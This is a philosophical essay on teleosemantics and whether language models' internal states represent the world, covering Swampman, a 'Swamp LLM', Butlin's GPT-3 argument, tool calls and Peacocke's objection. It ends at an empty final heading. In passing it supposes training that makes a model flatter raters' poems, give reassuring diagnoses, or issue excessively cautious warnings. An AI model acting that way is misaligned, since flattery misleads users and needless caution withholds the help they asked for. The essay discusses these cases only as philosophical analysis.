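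Success semantics can answer part of this, because its standard of appropriateness comes from the agent's desires. A pupil who wants to hand over the right money but hands over 115 fails by that standard. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for its account of desires, which also need contents, than for its account of beliefs.

Whyte proposes that, for the most basic desires, what fulfils a desire makes it go away and strengthens the behaviour that led to its fulfilment. He saw that this is too simple, because a woman who wants real cherries may not be able to tell them from good imitations. The imitations will stop the craving and send her back to the same shop, so by this test she wanted either one. Whyte therefore asks what would still satisfy her if her senses were sharper. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that nobody can say what would count as an improvement in her senses without first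 knowing what she wants. One possible reply is that sharper senses are simply senses that tell more things apart. But telling subatomic particles apart has no bearing on a desire for cherries, and a keener palate might change what she wants.

Appealing to history does not by itself answer Kripke. The past is finite too, and if nobody had ever added numbers as large as 57, every past sum would fit quaddition. A teleosemanticist can answer that people kept using "+" because the answers were sums, which helped them count sheep and settle bills, and that the words "unless a number is 57 or more" add nothing to this explanation. The pupil got "+" from those people, so his answer of 115 is wrong. This reply seems right, though it relies on a view about which explanations are good.

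### The man from the swamp

In 1987, Donald Davidson supplied the standard objection to theories that base content on history. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the particles there form an exact copy of Davidson. The copy behaves as Davidson would, and his friends notice no difference. But nothing ever selected the copy's heart for pumping, so it has no selected-effects function. The same is true of his brain states, so on standard teleosemantics they have no content and he has no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson offered the case as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which was historical but not teleological.

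Papineau explains why this is awkward. Contents are useful because the truth of a belief explains the success of actions based on it. Someone who believes there are lobsters in a bay puts traps there and, if the belief is true, catches lobsters. Swampman would put his traps in the same bay and catch the same lobsters.

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no contentful states. A good theory may overturn a few intuitions, as biology did when it stopped counting whales as fish. *What really lives in the swamp* traces Millikan's view to the claim that science needs groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so that what researchers learn about some members is likely to hold for others. People are alike because they share an evolutionary history, whereas Swampman is like them by luck. He therefore isn't human, and by the same reasoning his states aren't representations.

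Papineau now allows a different reply, on which teleosemantics is a discovery about the actual world and not an analysis of the everyday concept. On this reply, an imaginary Swampman doesn't count against teleosemantics, just as being able to imagine water with another composition doesn't count against chemistry. Papineau grants that if a swampman actually existed, he would have representations and teleosemantics would be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Schulte's objection that this concedes too much, because a theory that reduces representation to selection is incompatible with even the possibility of one without the other. The objection is strong. On the usual philosophical view, if water is H2O then nothing else could have been water, even if we can imagine otherwise, so the comparison with chemistry fits Millikan's reply better than Papineau's.

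Papineau also argues that leaving history out would gain nothing. One could define a watch as any portable thing that tracks the time, whether or not anyone made it for that purpose. But someone did make every actual watch for that purpose, and anyone who wants to understand the mechanism has to ask what the parts are for.

*What really lives in the swamp* accepts that Swampman fails as an example of a creature with representations, but uses him to test whether explanations in cognitive science depend on history. Suppose that Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither laboratory knows which man it has. Each would use the same methods to study its subject's memory and sense of direction, describe his brain in terms of representations, and predict his behaviour equally well. When researchers remove part of an animal's brain and an ability survives intact, they infer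 that the ability didn't depend on that part. By the same reasoning, the explanations don't depend on history, because they survive when the thought experiment removes it. Cao similarly objects that theories like Millikan's and Dretske's tie representation to how a system came to be, which fits badly with how cognitive scientists work.

The experiment shows that one can explain how a man finds his way home without knowing his ancestry, but it is less convincing about error. Both laboratories would count some of his answers as wrong because the experimenters had set him a task. In a reply to critics, Shea says that which behaviours count as successes is a question for theorists, and that cognitive scientists aren't the authorities on it. If the experimenters' choice were all that made an answer wrong, Swampman's contents would depend on an interpreter.

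### Two lucky models

Language models aren't swampmen, because they have a history of training, even though they never evolved. Landau and Keren point out that a theory based solely on evolution would struggle to account for such models, but most teleosemanticists also count learning as relevant history in some way. A downloaded copy of a model isn't a swampman either, because its weights come from the original's training, much as a child's heart descends from hearts that pumped.

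To get a proper parallel, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. This isn't going to happen. For a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, even if every bit were set by a fair coin toss, the chance would be 1 in 2 to the power of 112 billion. But if it did, the duplicate would answer questions about Australia just as well as the original.

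Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would still have no content. When it is created, nothing in the world has shaped or selected those states, so there is no objective basis for calling some outputs correct and others incorrect. Readers could find meaning in what it wrote, as they could in the ants' trail.

In their other case, "Lucky Pre-Training", one model goes through pre-training and post-training, while another goes through pre-training alone and arrives at the same weights by coincidence. The lucky model does have a history, so it has whatever content pre-training can provide. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training can provide some content about the world, at least in limited domains. But if a state in the first model got its content from post-training, the matching state in the lucky model lacks that content.

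In both models, an identical pattern of activity makes "Canberra" the most probable next token. Suppose that only post-training gives this pattern the function of leading to true answers. Then in the first model it represents that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but in the lucky model it represents at most that the text continues with "Canberra".

### How soon a duplicate would have content

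Some of the resistance to these verdicts comes from the thought that a duplicate would lack content for good. Shea avoids that result with a wider notion of function. Slightly simplified, an outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
2. Evolution, learning or the survival of the organism has stabilised the outcome, or somebody designed the system to produce it.

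A process stabilises an outcome when it makes the system keep producing it because of its past effects. Shea counts design as one of these processes because designed systems behave like systems shaped by the others, but sets it aside when explaining where content first comes from, since a designer already has thoughts. Landau and Keren list design among the possible sources of content in models, and that claim needs the same qualification.

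Shea imagines two macaques that lightning has created in a swamp. One reaches for grapes and gets them. The other consistently aims 15 degrees to one side and misses. According to Shea, neither is really succeeding or failing at first, because each simply has a disposition. After a while, the first macaque has eaten grapes, which has reinforced its way of reaching and kept it alive. Getting grapes is now one of its task functions, so missing one is a failure, and misrepresenting the grape's position could explain that failure. The other macaque's way of reaching has brought it no such benefit. A duplicate therefore soon begins to gain content piece by piece, starting with the things it has dealt with.

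Shea's view still implies that a swamp creature has no content at first, but he finds this more acceptable than the standard view, on which it would have none even after a long life of learning. The two views differ less than this suggests, because Papineau also counts some learning as a kind of selection, and Swampman can learn. Shea adds that an animal can acquire functions simply by doing things that keep it alive.

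*What really lives in the swamp* responds to these short histories by sending Swampman to the laboratory sooner. It also asks why teleosemanticists need evolution if a morning's learning is enough. Shea can reply that evolution is one source of functions among several and that none is necessary. The first objection is harder to answer, because the laboratory's explanations would presumably work just as well in Swampman's first minute as in his second hour.

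A model would have to wait longer than a macaque. Shea's clause about survival covers only organisms, which leaves learning, and chatting with a model doesn't ordinarily change its weights. The Swamp LLM could answer questions for years without acquiring a lasting task function, whereas the macaque might need an afternoon. (A user who replies "No, it's Canberra" does change what the model will say in the rest of that conversation. Whether this counts as learning depends on how long a new disposition has to last.)

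According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the duplicate functions that involve the world. The duplicate already gives the answers that such training rewards, so the training might hardly alter it, and its states would gain content mainly because the feedback left them as they were. This is odd but not absurd, because natural selection also maintains hearts that already work.

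### Same weights, different training

Suppose the lucky model and its post-trained twin both say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. On a dispositional account, their states have the same content, because the two models would respond the same way to every prompt and experiment. A defender of the account then has to explain why the answer is a mistake without mentioning what training rewarded. The defender could say that both models now have the goal of telling the truth, but whether models have stable goals is disputed. Without such a goal, the models are like the pupil who says 115, because nothing about their disposition to say "Sydney" makes the answer a mistake.

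A historical account can explain why the post-trained model has failed, provided that the training did favour true answers. But it also implies that the twins' states differ in content, even though neither what the models write nor any inspection of their weights or activity will reveal the difference. Someone who wanted to know what the states represent would have to read the training records. The twins behave identically, so the difference in content couldn't explain any difference in behaviour. It could explain only why the post-trained model came to have those states, and why "Sydney" is a failure for it.

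The historical account is easier to defend for actual models, because developers know how they trained them and none is an accidental duplicate of a trained model. A dispositional account needs a standard of error based on present dispositions alone every time an ordinary chatbot gets something wrong.

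## Whether producing text can be the appropriate response

A language model on its own can only produce text, unlike a vervet, which can look up, or a frog, which can snap its tongue. In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that a system limited to text can still represent things other than words, depending on the job its text does. On his view, a medical chatbot could represent skin and rashes even if it had only ever dealt with text, whereas GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, could represent only words.

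Butlin's example came from Babylon Health, a private healthcare company in London, which claimed that its AI could "understand and recognise the unique way that humans express their symptoms". But its symptom checker worked by multiple choice. Butlin imagined the product that the company seemed to be aiming for. Patients would describe their symptoms in their own words, and the product would ask them follow-up questions and suggest a diagnosis.

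### From a system's job to its contents

Butlin's argument about GPT-3 goes roughly as follows:

1. A state that describes the world has the function of carrying information about it. The state can do this only when things are as it represents them, so its function determines what it represents.
2. The parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole. They carry information about whatever makes a difference to the system's success.
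3. GPT-3's function is to continue a text in a likely way.
4. To do this, GPT-3 needs information only about words, such as which ones are in the text so far and which ones tend to follow.
5. So GPT-3's states represent the words "skin" and "rash", but not skin or rashes.

The chatbot's function, by contrast, is to work out what is wrong with a patient and recommend something sensible. It most likely does this by building up a record during the conversation, for example that the patient has a red patch on one calf and lives in the tropics. The diagnosis will probably be right if the record is accurate and wrong if it isn't. So the record is about the patient's calf, even though everything in it arrived as text.

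Because parts get their functions from the whole, a chatbot could also represent a combination of symptoms that no patient has had before, just as a bee can dance for a spot that no bee has danced for. Butlin thinks that it would need to combine contents freely, since swelling matters in an ankle and in an abdomen, and that this would help it to qualify as having concepts. (He also thinks that it could share our concepts by using our words, but that is a separate argument.)

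The weakest part of the argument is the step from GPT-3's job to the information it needs. Suppose a clerk's only job is to guess the next word in patients' medical records. A clerk who worked out that a patient had shingles would guess better than one who knew only which words tend to go together. So a job that concerns only words can still require information about illness. Butlin admits that inferring contents from a system's job is uncertain, and this example shows one way the inference can go wrong.

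But, as with Canberra, knowing the facts helps predict the text only when the text agrees with them. If the doctor has mistakenly written "eczema", a clerk who correctly thinks "shingles" will guess the wrong word. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who treat Butlin's question as the crux of the debate, distinguish a language model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. Its proximate function is to predict the next token, and its ultimate functions are whatever it is supposed to achieve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They agree with Butlin that the proximate function looks inadequate for content about the world, but disagree with him about whether it is the model's only function.

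### Who was king before John?

GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, without seeing any worked examples. This suggested the objection that if GPT-3 could answer questions about kings and rivers, perhaps it represented them, and not just words.

Butlin replies with the example of asking GPT-3, "Who was the King of England immediately before John?" GPT-3 might answer "Richard I" because it represents that John succeeded Richard, or because it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Since common sentences are often true, the score fits either explanation. Butlin prefers the second, partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions.

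He is right that the score doesn't settle the matter, but the point about misconceptions is weak, because people repeat them too. A pupil who learns from a bad textbook that Henry II reigned immediately before John has a false belief about England rather than a true belief about textbooks. Anything that learns from unreliable sources will pick up their errors, whatever its states are about.

Post-training adds another possibility, because people rate a chatbot's answers. So there are at least three candidates for the condition that makes "Richard I" the right answer:

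- **Fact:** Richard reigned immediately before John.
- **Text:** texts usually say that he did.
- **Approval:** raters approve of the answer "Richard I".

In reality, all three conditions hold, so we can learn little from the correct answer. The table shows invented situations in which some of the conditions hold and others don't.

| Situation | Is "Richard I" right by fact? | By text? | By approval? |
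|---|---|---|---|
| A brother whom everyone has forgotten reigned for a week between Richard and John | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hoax has filled the web with "Henry II", but the raters know better | Yes | No | Yes |
| The raters' answer sheet has a misprint | Yes | Yes | No |

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies teleosemantics to this kind of choice and concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent how often words occur together. Fine-tuning redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. This puts the pre-trained model close to the text condition and the fine-tuned one somewhere near the approval condition. Belief and approval can differ, since a rater may approve of an answer for being polite or well written without believing it. The details of training determine which condition it favours.

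The trivia score suggests another objection to Butlin. Even if GPT-3 was built to continue text, people can use it to answer questions about history, which might give it a function that involves kings. Butlin answers by distinguishing two kinds of function that artefacts can have. An artefact's proper function is the intended performance that guided its making or modification, and so caused it to have the properties it has. An expedient function is a use that had no influence on the artefact's form. A screwdriver has the proper function of turning screws and, in many households, the expedient function of opening tins of paint.

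According to Butlin, only proper functions fix content. When we explain what a system does by citing the content of its states, we refer to a disposition that an earlier selection process shaped. GPT-3's developers shaped it to predict words. Someone who later used it in a quiz didn't shape it, so the quiz can't make its states be about Richard.

This is plausible, but it depends on what the proper function is, and not everybody agrees with Butlin about that. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that the designers of a language model intend it to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries, and that this is its proper function in Millikan's sense. If so, the answer "Richard I" has to meet the fact condition. But under Butlin's definition, an intention counts only if it affected how the thing turned out. A company might sincerely intend its model to tell the truth but train it in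 a way that rewards something else.

The definition also refers to the maker's intentions. A chatbot that represents rashes only because its makers wanted it to gets its content from them, as a fuel gauge does. Butlin's argument can avoid this problem if "proper function" means what training selected the system to do. The change in definition makes little difference for GPT-3, since its makers intended it to predict words and trained it to do that. It could make a large difference for a medical chatbot, whose makers may intend accurate diagnoses while the training rewards answers that patients find reassuring.

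### Where a chain of representations ends

Butlin's chatbot may do nothing except write, so his argument assumes that writing can be an appropriate response to a rash. One might doubt this because the appropriate response to a rash seems to be putting cream on it, while a paragraph about rashes seems to be a response to a question.

In Papineau's schema, the response B can be any behaviour that serves the end E. When a vervet sees an eagle and gives an alarm call, the call does nothing to the eagle, but it is appropriate to the eagle's presence because other vervets will look up. Human assertion often works in the same way. Suppose a passenger who is reading the map tells the driver to turn left at the church. The passenger's belief leads only to words, but it is still a belief about the road, and it is wrong if there is no turning at the church.

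Papineau also allows consumers inside a single head that only make further representations, as when the visual system builds representations of objects from representations of edges. Similarly, in a language model, one layer's state about Richard could help a later layer produce a state about the succession, which could then help produce the word "Richard".

A chain of representations that each serve only to produce the next seems to need an end. Suppose that A's only job is to help produce B, B's only job is to help produce C, and so on forever. A is accurate if it leads to an accurate B, and B is accurate if it leads to an accurate C, but nothing in the series determines whether any of these states is about kings or fish. This is the same regress that arises with interpreters, except that mechanisms take the place of people. Papineau ends the regress at action, and the chain in the visual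 system does lead to movement. One might conclude that a system that only makes representations has no content.

To stop the regress, a chain has to end in a result that counts as success without further interpretation, but that result needn't be a bodily movement. In pre-training, the chain ends when the model's prediction matches or fails to match the next token in the text. A match isn't about anything, so the regress stops there. But whether there is a match depends only on words, and content about Richard requires a function that involves the world. Movement usually provides such a function, because a monkey can't drink from a stream that isn't there, but it may not be the only way to get one.

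Raters could also supply such an end. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simplified form of post-training in which raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. The model still only writes, but if the raters are good, an answer's success depends on how things are and not just on which words usually go together.

The judges' beliefs already have content, but this doesn't restart the regress, because that content comes from the judges' own histories. It does let a sceptic insist that the model's answers have to meet only the approval condition. How convincing this is depends on how the judges find things out. A doctor who examines the patient before rating the chatbot's diagnosis can see whether there is a rash, whatever the patient typed. A judge rating an answer about Richard I can only consult chronicles and histories, which are more texts, though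 better ones than the average web page. So the fact condition is easier to defend for answers about rashes than for answers about medieval kings.

Butlin has a different reason for caring about what happens at the end of a chain. In separate work on what makes something a representation, he argues that having a producer and a consumer isn't enough. When someone fires a flintlock pistol, the trigger mechanism produces a spark that makes the powder explode, but it would be silly to say that the spark represents that someone has pulled the trigger. Similarly, the brain releases the hormone vasopressin when the blood is too concentrated, and the hormone makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Calling it a message to the kidneys adds nothing to that explanation.

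Butlin thinks the powder and the kidneys are too passive. An ant that smells an alarm chemical turns and runs towards the source, but it also turns and runs on many other occasions. So the ant has one mechanism that registers the chemical and a separate one that produces running, and the chemical coordinates behaviour that the ant can also produce without it. Butlin proposes that this kind of separation is enough to make a signal a representation, though he doesn't claim that every representation needs it.

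Butlin found the proposal hard to apply to brains. In people, one brain area represents how rewarding various outcomes would be, which helps determine the values of the available actions. If the response to these states is just to produce further states, there may be no separate mechanism, since registering the reward values and calculating with them could be a single process. If the response is what the person eventually does, the separation is clear, because selecting an action and carrying it out are different processes. Butlin counts this in favour of treating the whole action as the response.

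The same choice arises for a language model. Between one layer and the next, it is hard to tell a mechanism that registers a state from one that responds to it, and a critic could compare the whole sequence to the pistol. The comparison is less apt if the response is the printed answer, because the machinery that prints "Richard I" can print it in reply to many questions and can print other answers too. This isn't conclusive, since Butlin also argues that having several possible triggers doesn't guarantee two mechanisms. For example, vasopressin wouldn't become a message if a second hormone had the same effect on the kidneys.

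### Chatbots that are also language models

Butlin's two classes were easy to tell apart in 2021 because GPT-3 existed and the medical chatbot was still hypothetical. Today's assistants belong to both classes, because developers pre-train them on text, as they did GPT-3, and then post-train them to be helpful and accurate. A clinic can then turn a general assistant into a triage service with a page of instructions, without changing the model's weights.

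Diagnosis looks like an expedient function of the model, because the clinic's use of the model had no influence on its weights. But it looks like a proper function of the service, which consists of the model, the instructions and perhaps a medical database, because somebody put these together in order to diagnose people. The same activity in the same network belongs to both the model and the service. Butlin's argument derives the contents of the parts from the job of the whole, so those contents aren't definite until someone specifies what the whole is.

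In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears content in systems that combine a language model with memory, search and other software. It might be the model, a planning module, the temporary state of the entire system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different components may get content from different histories. On that approach, the clinic's instructions would give the model no new content, since writing instructions selects nothing inside it. If the model's states are about rashes, that is because of earlier training.

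*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that post-training contributes relatively little to a model's abilities, so it would be odd if it determined whether the model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since many simple animals have states with content and a system could do impressive things without any. This reply seems right, because a small amount of training can change what counts as success without making the system much better at anything.

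Letting patients send photographs of their rashes doesn't help much either, because it gives the chatbot another kind of input without giving its responses another purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system trained only to match pictures with captions succeeds when it pairs them correctly, whatever the pictures show.

### Is a tool call a response in the world?

Many current systems use tool calls to run code, edit files and send emails. Lin (2026) describes the usual cycle. The model receives a request and a list of available tools, then writes structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software reads this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then calls another tool or writes its final answer.

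Envisioning's *Tool Call* concludes that a tool call is text and not an action, since nothing happens until other software executes it. *LLM Tool Calling* says that tools turn a language model from a text generator into a controller. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither settles whether the response is linguistic. A frog's brain catches insects only by sending nerve impulses, which do nothing without working muscles. We still count the snap of the tongue as the frog's response, because the impulses' function is to move the tongue. If a tool call's function is to get a file deleted, the deletion can be part of the response in the same way.

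The software that reads the call even passes Butlin's test for an active consumer. One part recognises the request and another deletes the file, and the second part would work equally well if a person clicked a button, so the call is unlike the spark in the pistol. However, the call is more like an order than a description, and the content that matters for Butlin's argument belongs to the state that produced it, such as a state representing that the file is out of date.

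Whether that state gets its content from the deletion depends on training. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare two kinds of robot. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction down into simple steps for a separate controller to carry out. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so they hold that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. RT-2 starts from a model that learned from text and images, but its developers trained it to produce movements that achieve particular goals, so its states can acquire functions that concern the objects it handles. By the same reasoning, a model that only receives a list of tools in its instructions is like SayCan, and a model whose training rewards completed tasks is more like RT-2.

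Suppose someone asks an assistant to move a dentist's appointment, and a state in the model leads it to request a change to the entry for three o'clock on Friday. If the entry is actually for four o'clock, the software finds nothing to move and the task fails. Success depends on the entry's actual time, regardless of what time texts usually give for such appointments or whether the request would have looked good to a rater. If the model was trained on many tasks like this, there is a good case that the state represents the time of the entry rather than which words are likely.

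The training would have gone the same way if the dentist had retired, as long as the calendar stayed the same, and developers can train a model on dummy calendars that belong to nobody. So this kind of training supports content about entries, files and programs more directly than content about dentists. Some tools, such as web search, provide even less support. If the assistant searches for the king before John, it gets back more text, so the fact and text conditions are as hard to separate as before. Butlin mentions that his chatbot could alert the emergency services. If its training depended on whether the ambulance found a sick person, that training might support content about the patient.

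Teleosemantics can't rule out producing text as a response on the grounds that action requires an agent with intentions of its own. An intention already has content, and the frog manages without any. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea separates the question of whether a system is an agent from the question of whether it has representations. He argues that an agent needs some unity of purpose, so that its actions don't keep undoing each other. A realist about inner representations doesn't have to require such unity before saying that a system has them. An assistant that booked a flight and then cancelled it to save money would be a poor agent, but it could still have a state that correctly represented that the flight was on Tuesday.

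## Contents that serve no practical need

When an assistant moves an appointment, its success depends on what is in the calendar. But much of what chatbots write about, and much of what people think about, doesn't affect whether any task succeeds. Someone can believe that there are infinitely many prime numbers, or that a certain galaxy contains a trillion stars, and never act on that belief. If content is the condition under which a response succeeds, it isn't obvious how such beliefs have content.

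Teleosemantic theories also have trouble with things that matter to every action. They need a rule that excludes oxygen from the content of a vervet's eagle call but still allows chemists to think about oxygen and physicists to think about quarks, which are present whenever anything succeeds or fails.

### The salt in another galaxy

Christopher Peacocke made the best-known objection of this kind in his 1992 book *A Study of Concepts*. He argued that success conditions yield only a reduced content, which covers only what could affect the believer.

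Suppose a cook believes that all salt dissolves in water. Her belief covers the salt in her kitchen, but also any salt in a galaxy so distant that nothing happening there now will ever affect anyone on Earth. Applied to her, the objection goes roughly as follows:

1. According to teleosemantics, the content of her belief is the condition that explains why acting on such beliefs has succeeded.
2. Her soup, like everyone else's, turns out well as long as the salt that can affect people on Earth dissolves.
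3. The salt in the distant galaxy makes no difference to anybody's success.
4. So her belief is only that all salt that can affect us dissolves.

If salt is the same everywhere, as it presumably is, both the full belief and the reduced one are true. But if the distant salt didn't dissolve, the full belief would be false and the reduced one would still be true. The cook would probably agree with Peacocke, because if she could somehow find out about the distant salt, she would say she had been wrong.

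The objection has the same form as the argument that pre-training gives a model no content about Canberra, since in both cases the fact in question makes no difference to success. Anyone who uses that argument against language models should check that it doesn't also imply that people can't think about distant galaxies.

Peacocke's own theory starts from inference instead of action. Ludwig (1994) explains in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* that the theory defines a concept by what a thinker has to do to possess it. To have the concept "and", a thinker must find it compelling to infer a conjunction from its two claims, and each claim from the conjunction, without deriving these steps from anything else. "And" then means whatever makes those steps preserve truth. A similar condition for "all" could require the thinker to accept the step from "all salt dissolves" to "this salt dissolves" for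 any salt, near or far. The cook's belief would then cover the distant salt.

Ludwig points out that "and" is one of the most favourable cases. He thinks the most important question is whether many concepts have a possession condition that doesn't presuppose the concept. He also notes that Peacocke's condition implies that the steps are correct, so it may assume part of what teleosemantics is meant to explain.

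Peacocke's approach would give different results for different concepts when applied to language models. A model that reliably moves from "A and B" to "A" meets at least part of the condition for "and", whether or not it has any needs. But the condition for "red" includes a disposition to form beliefs about things one perceives, which a model that receives only text can't have.

Robert Brandom makes a broader complaint about pragmatist theories of meaning, the tradition that success semantics comes from. He says they focus on the actions a belief leads to, and neglect both what supports the belief and the other beliefs it leads to. An astronomer's belief that a galaxy has a trillion stars rests on measurements of its light and supports conclusions about its mass, even if nobody acts on those conclusions. The complaint is fair against a theory that defines truth conditions by the success of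 actions alone. Papineau can take the astronomer's conclusions into account, because he allows consumers that only produce further representations.

### How an idle belief can get content

The best reply to Peacocke is that most beliefs don't have to acquire their content individually. Papineau illustrates this with Millikan's example of the chameleon, whose camouflage system has the function of matching its skin to whatever is behind it. If the chameleon sits on a branch whose shade no chameleon has matched before, its new colour still has the function of matching that branch. Papineau calls this a derived function because it comes from the system that produced the colour. Bee dances for new locations work the same way.

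He applies the idea to thought using the example "old tables make good toothpicks", which he doubts anyone had thought before he wrote it. The thought gets its function, and so its truth condition, from the system that builds complex thoughts out of simpler concepts. Similarly, "salt" can get its content from use in kitchens and "galaxy" from use at telescopes, and a belief that combines them can have content even if it is useless.

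Derived functions also help explain the content of mathematical beliefs. Mathematical truths couldn't have been false, so all of them hold whenever any action succeeds. Success conditions alone therefore can't distinguish the belief that there are infinitely many primes from the belief that two and two make four. The parts of these beliefs do distinguish them, because "prime" and "two" have different functions in other beliefs.

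Peacocke could apply his objection to the parts. Perhaps the cook's concept of salt is really a concept of salt that can affect us. Teleosemanticists can reply, as they did about quaddition, that the extra clause adds nothing to the explanation. Salt dissolves because water molecules pull its ions apart, whether or not it is within anyone's reach. This reply works well for "salt" and for other kinds whose members behave alike for a common reason. It is weaker for "all", because general beliefs have only ever been useful in cases within reach. Teleosemanticists might do better to borrow from Peacocke and say that selection favoured a single mechanism for moving from "all" to any instance, and that this mechanism works the same way however far away the instance is.

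The simple concepts still need functions of their own. Papineau finds it hard to believe that genes gave anyone the concept of a toothpick. He suggests that learning can give a concept its function, by keeping some responses because of their effects. He also mentions ways of thinking that children pick up from their parents, which can spread because they help the people who have them.

*Learning and Selection* objects that many learning processes aren't selection processes. It uses a slightly modified version of Hull, Langman and Glenn's account, on which selection requires repeated rounds of copying with variation. The environment must also affect which variants get copied more. Trial and error fits this account fairly well, but a student who picks up the word "quark" from one lecture hasn't tried out several variants and kept the best. Her concept would have to derive its function from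 that of the ability to learn words from other people.

Model training is a borderline case. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that mutations are random, whereas training moves weights in the direction of lower loss. It argues that this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because evolution and training both create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. It doesn't address the fact that training usually changes one network gradually instead of copying the best of many. A strict account of selection might exclude training for that reason. But a selected-effects function can also come from learning, which needn't involve copying, so training can still qualify.

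Another reply to Peacocke is that an idle belief could guide action if combined with the right desires and other beliefs. Suppose someone believes that the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. If she used this belief to answer a quiz question, her success would depend on what is written on the quizmaster's card, but if she used it to work out how bright a star in Andromeda would look through a telescope, her success would depend on how far away the galaxy is. So some possible uses give better support than others to the view that the belief is about the galaxy.

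If a galaxy can never affect a person, her beliefs about it are useful only for things like answering a quiz question, unless she wants to have true beliefs about the galaxy. That desire would be satisfied only if the galaxy were as she thinks. But the desire is already about the galaxy, so it can't explain how her thoughts came to be about it.

Papineau replied that beliefs that help because they are false have a second function besides guiding action, just as large earlobes can help with both hearing and temperature control. This reply works only if the belief does guide action. Suppose a man takes comfort in believing that his late father was a war hero, but never acts on it. All the benefit comes from the comfort, which would be the same if the belief were false. The belief is about his father because the concepts in it, such as "father" and "hero", have functions in other thoughts. A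 second function doesn't explain this. So the appeal to derived functions is the most important of the three replies, and the other two often depend on it.

### Whether a model has a practical core

Language models also recombine familiar parts into sentences that nobody has written before. Training shaped their general ability to do this, not each sentence separately, so their states could have derived functions, as a chameleon's new colour does.

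A derived function inherits its purpose from the function it derives from. Selection shaped the chameleon's colour-changing system to match backgrounds, so any new colour it produces is also for matching backgrounds. Similarly, if training kept a model's states for "salt" and "galaxy" only because they helped to predict text, a new combination of those states would also be for predicting text. People can build other thoughts on a core of practical concepts, such as salt and tables, which they use in cooking and eating, but a model seems to have no such core.

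A language model might need only a small core of contents grounded in practical tasks to represent things that serve no practical need. Suppose training on calendar tasks has given a model's state for "before" a function that depends on the actual order of the entries. If the model uses the same state when it writes that Richard I reigned before John, the state could also mean "before" there, though the content of "reigned" would need another source. How much other content the core can contribute to depends on how much the model reuses its states, which researchers can find out only by examining its internals.

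Predicting text might even produce something like a practical core. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that a model could represent the world in order to predict text, since some grasp of physics would help it predict a physics textbook. This is more convincing if the model also keeps track of writers. In the clerk who guesses the next word in medical records, one state might register that the patient has shingles and another that the doctor is competent. Together they lead to the guess "shingles", which will be right if the patient has shingles and the doctor has written the correct diagnosis. If the second state instead registers that this doctor mistakes every rash for eczema, the clerk will guess "eczema", even though the first state hasn't changed.

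On Papineau's proposal for sets of beliefs, the first state's content is what it contributes to the success of the different sets that include it. "The patient has shingles" fits that role well. A sceptic can say that the state represents what a competent doctor would write, and the two readings agree whenever competent doctors are right. So the example doesn't prove that a predictor's states are about patients, but it shows that a system whose only job is prediction could have states whose contribution doesn't change when the text is wrong. The case for content about patients would be much weaker if the model had only one state, for the likely diagnosis in the text.

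Papineau's reply about useful false beliefs also applies to language models, with the same limitation. Suppose raters like to hear that their poems are good, and training gives a model a state that leads it to praise them. If the state only earns approval, it is like a belief that only raises morale, and there is little reason to say that it represents the poem as good. If the state also determines which lines the model suggests changing, and training rewarded changes that improved the poems, then it has a second function, which it can perform well only if it accurately reflects the poem.

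### Four candidates for a model's ends

Applying the schema to a whole model requires deciding what the model's ends are. Suppose someone describes a mushroom with white gills and a ring around the stem and asks whether it is safe to eat. A state in the model leads it to answer, "No, it could be a death cap." The table shows the condition under which this answer would serve each of four possible ends.

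| End | The warning serves it if |
|---|---|
| Low prediction loss | Text like this continues with a warning |
| Being kept and copied | Warnings like this lead developers to keep the model |
| The user's aims | The mushroom is dangerous and the user wants a safe dinner |
| The developer's aims | The warning is what the developer wants in such a case |

Low prediction loss is the clearest goal because it has an exact definition and explains why the pre-trained weights have the values they do. It also most directly favours content about text, although the clerk example shows that states further back could have other contents.

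Developers keep some versions of a language model, run many copies of them and retire others, which is the closest equivalent to survival and reproduction. But if the frog's state doesn't represent a chance to leave descendants, a model's state about mushrooms shouldn't represent a chance to stay in service. Choosing between a few versions of a whole model is also too coarse to explain why the model has one particular state.

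Papineau's appeal to specific functions, which keeps the frog's state from being about nutrients, might also keep the model's state from being about mushrooms. The most immediate thing a model's final layers do is make one token more probable than the others, and in pre-training the only benefit comes from getting that token right.

The user's aims look more promising. The model could be the producer, like a vervet that gives an alarm call, and the user could be the consumer, who eats the mushroom or throws it away. The warning's content would then concern the mushroom.

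But users' aims differ. A novelist might ask the same question to write a scene in which a character makes a believable mistake, and would be happy with a false answer. Millikan's requirement that the producer and consumer be shaped to cooperate may hold to some extent for the model and its users, if users' feedback goes into training and they stop relying on a model that misleads them. Even so, the user reads the warning as an English sentence, which already has a meaning. The user's aims may therefore explain the content of the output better than they explain the content of the model state that produced it.

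The developer might want the model to be accurate, but also to be polite and avoid lawsuits. Like any designer's intentions, these aims can give the model interpreter-independent content only by affecting its training. If the developer wants accurate answers but the training rewards excessive caution, the state's function might be to occur whenever a warning would look prudent, whether or not the mushroom is a death cap.

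### Whether the outputs reveal stable goals

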